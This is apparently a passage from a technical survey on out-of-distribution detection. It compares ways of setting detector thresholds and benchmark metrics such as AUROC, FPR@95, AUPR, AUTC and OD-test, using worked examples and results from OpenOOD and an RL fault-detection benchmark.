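4. It adds a margin for error that holds at all times and for all thresholds together, then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

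The threshold begins low, so the system flags everything, and rises as labels accumulate and the margin shrinks. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays within the target with high probability if the OOD inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Harmless drift in the ID inputs does not affect this guarantee, because the miss rate depends only on OOD inputs, but the drift can increase the number of false alarms and therefore the expert's workload.

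A simulation with two bell curves about 2.9 standard deviations apart measured how many inputs the expert had to label before the system could accept any by itself.

| OOD share of inputs | Inputs before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

In each case, the system had received about 354 OOD inputs by that point. At a base rate of 1%, an expert would probably have to label around 35,000 inputs to get there. The expert also has to keep reviewing accepted inputs indefinitely. For a service that receives a million ID inputs a day, checking 20% of the accepted ones would mean up to 200,000 reviews daily. A lower rate is possible, but it widens the margin.

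With CIFAR-10 as ID, the method kept the miss rate at or below 5%, while a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ID images had a far higher miss rate. The margin required by the proof can be too cautious in practice, so these experiments used a narrower one, with constants chosen by simulation.

The proof no longer applies when the OOD inputs change. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by replacing digits, house numbers and textures with images closer to CIFAR-10 after 50,000 inputs. The miss rate rose above 5% until the threshold adjusted. The system adapted faster when it used only the most recent OOD labels, but having fewer labels widened the margin and caused more false alarms.

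Labels can improve the score as well as the threshold. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) periodically retrains a small network on the OOD inputs that experts have found. Starting from the energy score on CIFAR-10, this method eventually accepted over 40% more ID images than adjusting the threshold alone, while keeping the miss rate below 5%. When the OOD data changed, however, the miss rate rose further above the target than it did with a fixed score, because the network had specialized in the earlier outliers.

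A small number of labels can be enough for some purposes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of unsafe inputs to language models, built from safe examples alone. Using 1% OOD data to adjust the scores separately for each group of similar inputs made its performance nearly optimal.

Yamada and colleagues assume that the experts label every input correctly. They consider only new classes, and leave changes such as noise or lower resolution to future work. An expert who receives a familiar lesion with a pen mark beside it would need instructions on whether to label it ID or OOD, and the threshold would adjust to the resulting labels.

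## How benchmarks score detectors across thresholds

Teams usually look at benchmark results before they set a detector's threshold, and most benchmarks report metrics that don't require one. Hendrycks and Gimpel started this practice in 2016. They noted that accuracy can mislead, since a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 99% of inputs are ID. Any fixed threshold also reflects a trade-off between misses and false alarms. They wrote that AUROC "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), AUROC is the standard metric on the leaderboard of OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

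### What each metric keeps and discards

As the threshold falls, a detector catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it depends only on which input scores higher in each pair of one ID and one OOD input.

Suppose two detectors score the same 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs. From the highest score to the lowest, they rank them as follows:

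- Detector A puts nine OOD inputs first, then all 20 ID inputs, then the last OOD input.
- Detector B puts two ID inputs first, then all 10 OOD inputs, then the other 18 ID inputs.

Suppose two detectors score 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, which form 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. Higher scores mean an input is more likely to be OOD. Detector A misranks 20 pairs because it scores one OOD input below every ID input. Detector B also misranks 20 pairs, because it scores two ID inputs above every OOD input. Both therefore rank 90% of pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 90%. But if each may flag only one ID input, a false alarm rate of 5%, detector A catches nine of the 10 OOD inputs and detector B catches none.

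| Metric | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms (FPR@95) | 10% | 100% |
| False alarm rate when catching at least 95% of OOD inputs | 100% | 10% |
| AUPR, OOD as positive | 93% | 68% |
| AUPR, ID as positive | 87% | 97% |
| Lowest detection error | 5% | 5% |

FPR@95 measures a detector at only one point on the curve. Detector A looks far better at that point, but at a 10% false-alarm rate, detector B would catch every out-of-distribution input and detector A would still miss one.

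The third row is the other quantity that papers call FPR@95, and it reverses the order. Its threshold depends on the scores of the OOD test inputs, so nobody could set it before seeing them. *What Information Matters?* (2026), which tests detectors on graph data, uses this version and lists it among metrics that are "independent of the threshold". The researcher doesn't choose a threshold, but only because the test labels determine it.

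AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught. This version penalizes detector B because its first two flags are false alarms. With ID as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. This version penalizes detector A because the input it accepts most readily is OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, combines the two versions into a harmonic mean. This would give detector A 90% and detector B 80%, which hides that detector B scores higher on one of the two versions.

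Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the base rate in the test set. If the test set had 10 times as many ID inputs, spread the same way through the ranking, both AUROCs would stay at 90%. With OOD as positive, detector A's AUPR would fall only from 93% to 90%, but detector B's would fall from 68% to 21%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show the same effect. Their softmax score had an AUROC of 95% both in separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and in separating news stories from stories on new subjects. With OOD as positive, its AUPR was 97% in the first test, where 67% of inputs were OOD, and 60% in the second, where 7% were.

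AUPR is therefore informative when the test set has the same base rate as the deployed system. In most benchmarks, the base rate simply results from how many images each dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors on 45,000 ID images. Two of their OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, have 49,000 and 5,879 images, so the base rate is 52% with SSB-hard and 12% with NINCO.

Some papers report a detector's best accuracy across all thresholds, or its lowest detection error (the average of the false alarm and miss rates). Both detectors in the example have a lowest detection error of 5%, which doesn't show that detector A's errors are all misses and detector B's are all false alarms. Finding the threshold that gives the best result also requires the test labels.

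### Why a good ranking may not come with a usable threshold

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Two such scores also have the same FPR@95. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm therefore changes neither metric, although it moves the threshold.

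This makes sense if the aim is to compare scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the likelihood ratio is the best score for every user, and "only the threshold varies". A detector that used the exact ratio would have the highest curve at every false alarm rate, and therefore the highest AUROC. Real detectors only approximate the ratio, and their curves can cross, as those of detectors A and B do.

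AUROC also doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen earlier will still work. Suppose all ID scores lie between 0 and 1 and all OOD scores between 2 and 3, so a threshold of 1.5 makes no errors. If a new camera adds 5 to every score, the AUROC is still 100%, but the old threshold flags every input as OOD.

*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text on local news, which differed from its training data. The detector separated human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.995, but its scores had shifted systematically, and it needed a new threshold to balance precision and recall. The paper treats performance with a threshold tuned on the local news itself as an upper limit, since a real user would have to set the threshold on earlier validation data.

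### One threshold for several OOD datasets

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize benchmarks for treating each pairing of an ID dataset with an OOD dataset as a separate task, often with its own threshold. A deployed system needs a single threshold for all its inputs.

The objection applies to the lowest detection error and to the version of FPR@95 that catches 95% of each OOD dataset. It does not apply to the miss-rate version, which uses the same threshold for all OOD datasets because that threshold depends only on ID scores. It also does not apply to averaging AUROC over several OOD datasets, since the average equals the AUROC for an equal mixture of them.

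To show how much the threshold matters, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with CIFAR-10 as ID. SNGP is a network whose features are meant to preserve distances between inputs and whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain far from its training data. The OOD test sets were Tiny ImageNet, the LSUN scene photographs and the SVHN house numbers. The researchers tried two global thresholds, one that gave a 5% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 and another that made the false alarm rate equal to the miss rate on CIFAR-100, which served as a validation set.

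| | ODIN: Tiny ImageNet | ODIN: LSUN | ODIN: SVHN | SNGP: Tiny ImageNet | SNGP: LSUN | SNGP: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Missed at 5% false alarms | 4% | 11% | 51% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Missed at the CIFAR-100 threshold | 0.5% | 2% | 17% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images but half of the house numbers. A threshold tailored to the house numbers would have given 18.5% false alarms and 18.5% missed house numbers, but a user who did not expect house numbers could not have chosen that threshold. SNGP did worse than ODIN on Tiny ImageNet but better on the other two datasets, so a team that tested only on Tiny ImageNet would have picked ODIN.

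The CIFAR-100 threshold sharply reduced misses because CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images and require a stricter cutoff. But this stricter cutoff also led to false alarm rates of 20% for ODIN and 16% for SNGP.

For each detector, the dataset with the lowest AUROC also had the most misses, but AUROC did not show how common those misses were. A reader would be unlikely to guess from an AUROC of 89.9% that the detector misses half the images at the conventional threshold.

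### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also proposed a metric called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They illustrated the need for it with two imaginary detectors that both have a perfect AUROC. The first has a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, so many thresholds work, while the second has almost no gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

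AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold $t$ and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{FA}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \mathrm{Miss}(t)\,dt\right)$$

The best value is 0, which a detector gets only if it scores every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1. A random detector gets 0.5.

The formula turns out to be simpler than it looks. The false alarm rate at $t$ is the share of ID scores above $t$, and the area under that curve is just the average ID score, $m_{\text{ID}}$. By the same reasoning, the area under the miss curve is one minus the average OOD score, $m_{\text{OOD}}$. So

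$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 + m_{\text{ID}} - m_{\text{OOD}}}{2}.$$

AUTC thus depends only on the gap between the two average scores, not on how much the scores overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's average scores were 0.45 for ID and 0.78 for OOD, giving an AUTC of 0.34. SNGP's were 0.03 and 0.50, giving an AUTC of 0.26. SNGP therefore has the better (lower) AUTC, although at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 14% of the OOD images and ODIN missed 4%.

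A more basic objection is that rescaling the scores changes AUTC without changing any decision a user could make. If every ID input scores 0.4 and every OOD input scores 0.6, the AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.9 improves the AUTC to 0.1, but every threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that flags the same inputs. AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same, by the theorem of Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations.

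Stretching the score scale widens the gap between ID and OOD scores, but it can also enlarge a user's error in placing the threshold, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily offer more protection. For example, a user who sets the threshold at the 95% quantile of ID scores gets the same detector before and after the stretch. A wide gap would be better evidence of protection if all detectors reported scores in common units, such as the probability that an input is OOD. However, AUTC rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a calibrated probability would be closer to the middle, a limitation the AUTC paper acknowledges. The paper also notes that AUTC weights both types of error equally, and suggests reporting the two areas separately.

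The experiment does not show that AUTC adds anything to AUROC. When the researchers switched between the two global thresholds, the miss rate changed most on the dataset where each detector had its highest AUTC (SVHN for ODIN and Tiny ImageNet for SNGP), but each detector also had its lowest AUROC on that dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave to future work whether a wider gap makes detection more robust. Their advice on thresholds, which does not depend on AUTC, is to report errors at one threshold, set on ID data or on separate validation outliers, and to use that threshold for every OOD test set.

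### Tests that include the choice of threshold

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) introduced OD-test, which makes choosing the threshold part of the task. It uses three datasets at a time:

1. Train the underlying model on an ID dataset.
2. Choose the threshold, and any other settings, that best separate held-out ID inputs from a first outlier dataset.
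3. Measure accuracy on new ID inputs and a second outlier dataset, with equal weight on the two.
4. Repeat for every compatible combination and average the results.

The table shows the effect of this for the earlier bell curves, with outlier means of 2 and 4. It gives accuracy with equal weight on ID and OOD inputs.

| How the threshold is set | Outliers with mean 2 | Outliers with mean 4 | Average |
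|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, the best for each set | 84% | 98% | 91% |
| One threshold, the best for both together | 83% | 95% | 89% |
| Tuned on the other set, as in OD-test | 74% | 92% | 83% |

All three rows use the same score, so they have the same AUROC. The drop from 91% to 83% comes entirely from the threshold.

Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments on seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. They tested each method on 46 pairs of an ID dataset and an outlier dataset, and on 308 combinations of three that added a second outlier dataset. A network trained directly to separate the ID images from the first outlier dataset was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% when the outliers came from the second outlier dataset instead. Methods with more adjustable parts generally lost the most accuracy, because they could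 fit the particular outliers used for tuning. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%.

These results are from 2018, so they are weak evidence about today's detectors. Low accuracy in OD-test can also come from either a poor score or a misplaced threshold, and the average does not distinguish them. Reporting AUROC as well would help tell them apart, since a high AUROC with low OD-test accuracy suggests the threshold is misplaced.

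The same rotation can test a detector's internal settings. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) contrasts it with the "one-vs-one" evaluation common at the time, in which researchers tuned a detector on samples from the same OOD dataset they tested it on. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues do something in between. They tune on validation outliers whose classes do not appear in the test sets, but the images come from the same collections as some of the test images (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). They choose the settings with the best AUROC, so this step does not produce a threshold.

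A simpler protocol fixes one threshold for each detector and applies it everywhere. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) does this in the related field of AI-text detection. It picks the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on validation data, then keeps it for texts from other sources and AI models. Unlike OD-test, this protocol depends on one choice of validation data, but it takes much less work and is closer to what a user would do.

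A benchmark can also set a minimum standard for detectors. In the NINCO paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should flag. A detector fails a test if its miss rate exceeds a limit set by the user, for which they suggest 10%. They count failed tests instead of averaging miss rates because an average could hide a specific weakness. For example, some detectors caught most single-color images but failed completely on black ones, which a faulty camera could easily produce.

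### Near and far groups in OpenOOD

OpenOOD reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately because a single average over all OOD datasets mixes easy and hard cases. The first version, *OpenOOD*, defined near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift from the ID data, and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 sorts them by content for CIFAR and by difficulty for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROCs from version 1.5.

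| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ODIN | 79.9% | 79.3% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, three of these four detectors did slightly better on the near group, so similar content did not make the images harder to detect. With ImageNet as ID, all four did much worse on the near group. This is weak evidence that resemblance makes detection harder, because datasets were assigned to the ImageNet groups by difficulty. Those groups could also go out of date if new detectors performed well on NINCO.

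The near/far split is still useful for seeing where a method has improved. ASH, for example, beat softmax by 10.5 points on ImageNet's far group but by only 2.2 on the near group. Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD results had generally improved more slowly, and suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. With only two groups, the split measures difficulty more coarsely than the 64-cell IS-OOD grid.

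OpenOOD version 1.5 dates from June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in October 2024. Version 1.5 was still current in January 2026, when the OpenOOD leaderboard site, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), listed 40 methods and six benchmarks, two of them full-spectrum. Zhang and colleagues plan a second version that goes beyond image classification to object detection, image segmentation and language.

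### Alarms that come too late

Some detectors monitor a continuous process, where the timing of an alarm matters. *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests such detectors on a program trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine begins at step 166. The study compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, with 20 faulty runs for each.

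Ordinary AUROC would have been misleading here because some scores rise toward the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 when the study compared scores after the fault with scores before it. When the study compared the scores after the fault with scores from the same steps of a fault-free run, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. The table uses this second, fairer comparison.

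| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

The dynamics model predicts the craft's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and uses the prediction error as its score. It had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the fault began. The detector based on time-series features, which summarizes recent measurements, had nearly the same AUROC and an average delay of 49 steps.

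Most of this gap in delay probably comes from the threshold rule. The dynamics model's threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile, which is less strict. Many faulty steps scored higher than normal steps at the same point in time but stayed below the dynamics model's threshold. A lower threshold would have given earlier alarms but also more false ones. A short delay also doesn't prove that a detector is good, since one that always sounds the alarm has no delay. For the fault that changed the craft's motion only when the main engine fired, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

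For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the fewest false alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps. The exception was the main-engine fault, where the dynamics model had the higher AUROC (0.64 against 0.49) but time-series features gave fewer false alarms (76% against 88%). Both rates are too high for practical use, so this disagreement matters little. The delays matter more, because they come from thresholds set before the fault occurred.

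### Which protocol suits which use

AUROC suits researchers developing a new score who do not yet know who will use it. It requires no assumptions about how serious each type of error is or how common OOD inputs are, and reporting it separately for each OOD dataset shows where the score fails. AUROC is a poor basis for choosing between two finished detectors with similar values, because their ROC curves may cross, in which case the better detector depends on the threshold.

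A team that can tolerate a known rate of false alarms should compare miss rates at that rate. The threshold should come from held-out ID data, and the benchmark should also report the false alarm rate on fresh ID data, since drift can change it. The rate need not be 5%. A service that receives a million ID inputs a day might allow 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms a day. Measuring this rate takes a large test set, because 10,000 ID images would produce only about 10 false alarms. Results should be reported separately for each OOD dataset, because an average can be far from every individual result. ODIN's three miss rates at 5% false alarms average 22%, but none of them is close to 22%.

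OD-test suits a team that plans to tune on sample outliers but expects different ones in deployment. If the team also knows its error costs and the base rate of outliers, it can calculate the expected cost at the threshold it would use, which is more directly relevant than any area under a curve. AUPR is a reasonable substitute when the base rate is known but the costs are not, provided the test set has the same base rate. For a system that runs continuously, the delay before an alarm is informative only alongside the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

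None of these protocols suits a team that wants to catch a model's mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty estimation methods by how well they detected OOD inputs, and again by how well they identified inputs on which the model did worse than the best possible predictor. The two rankings were largely different, so such a team should test directly how well a detector finds errors.
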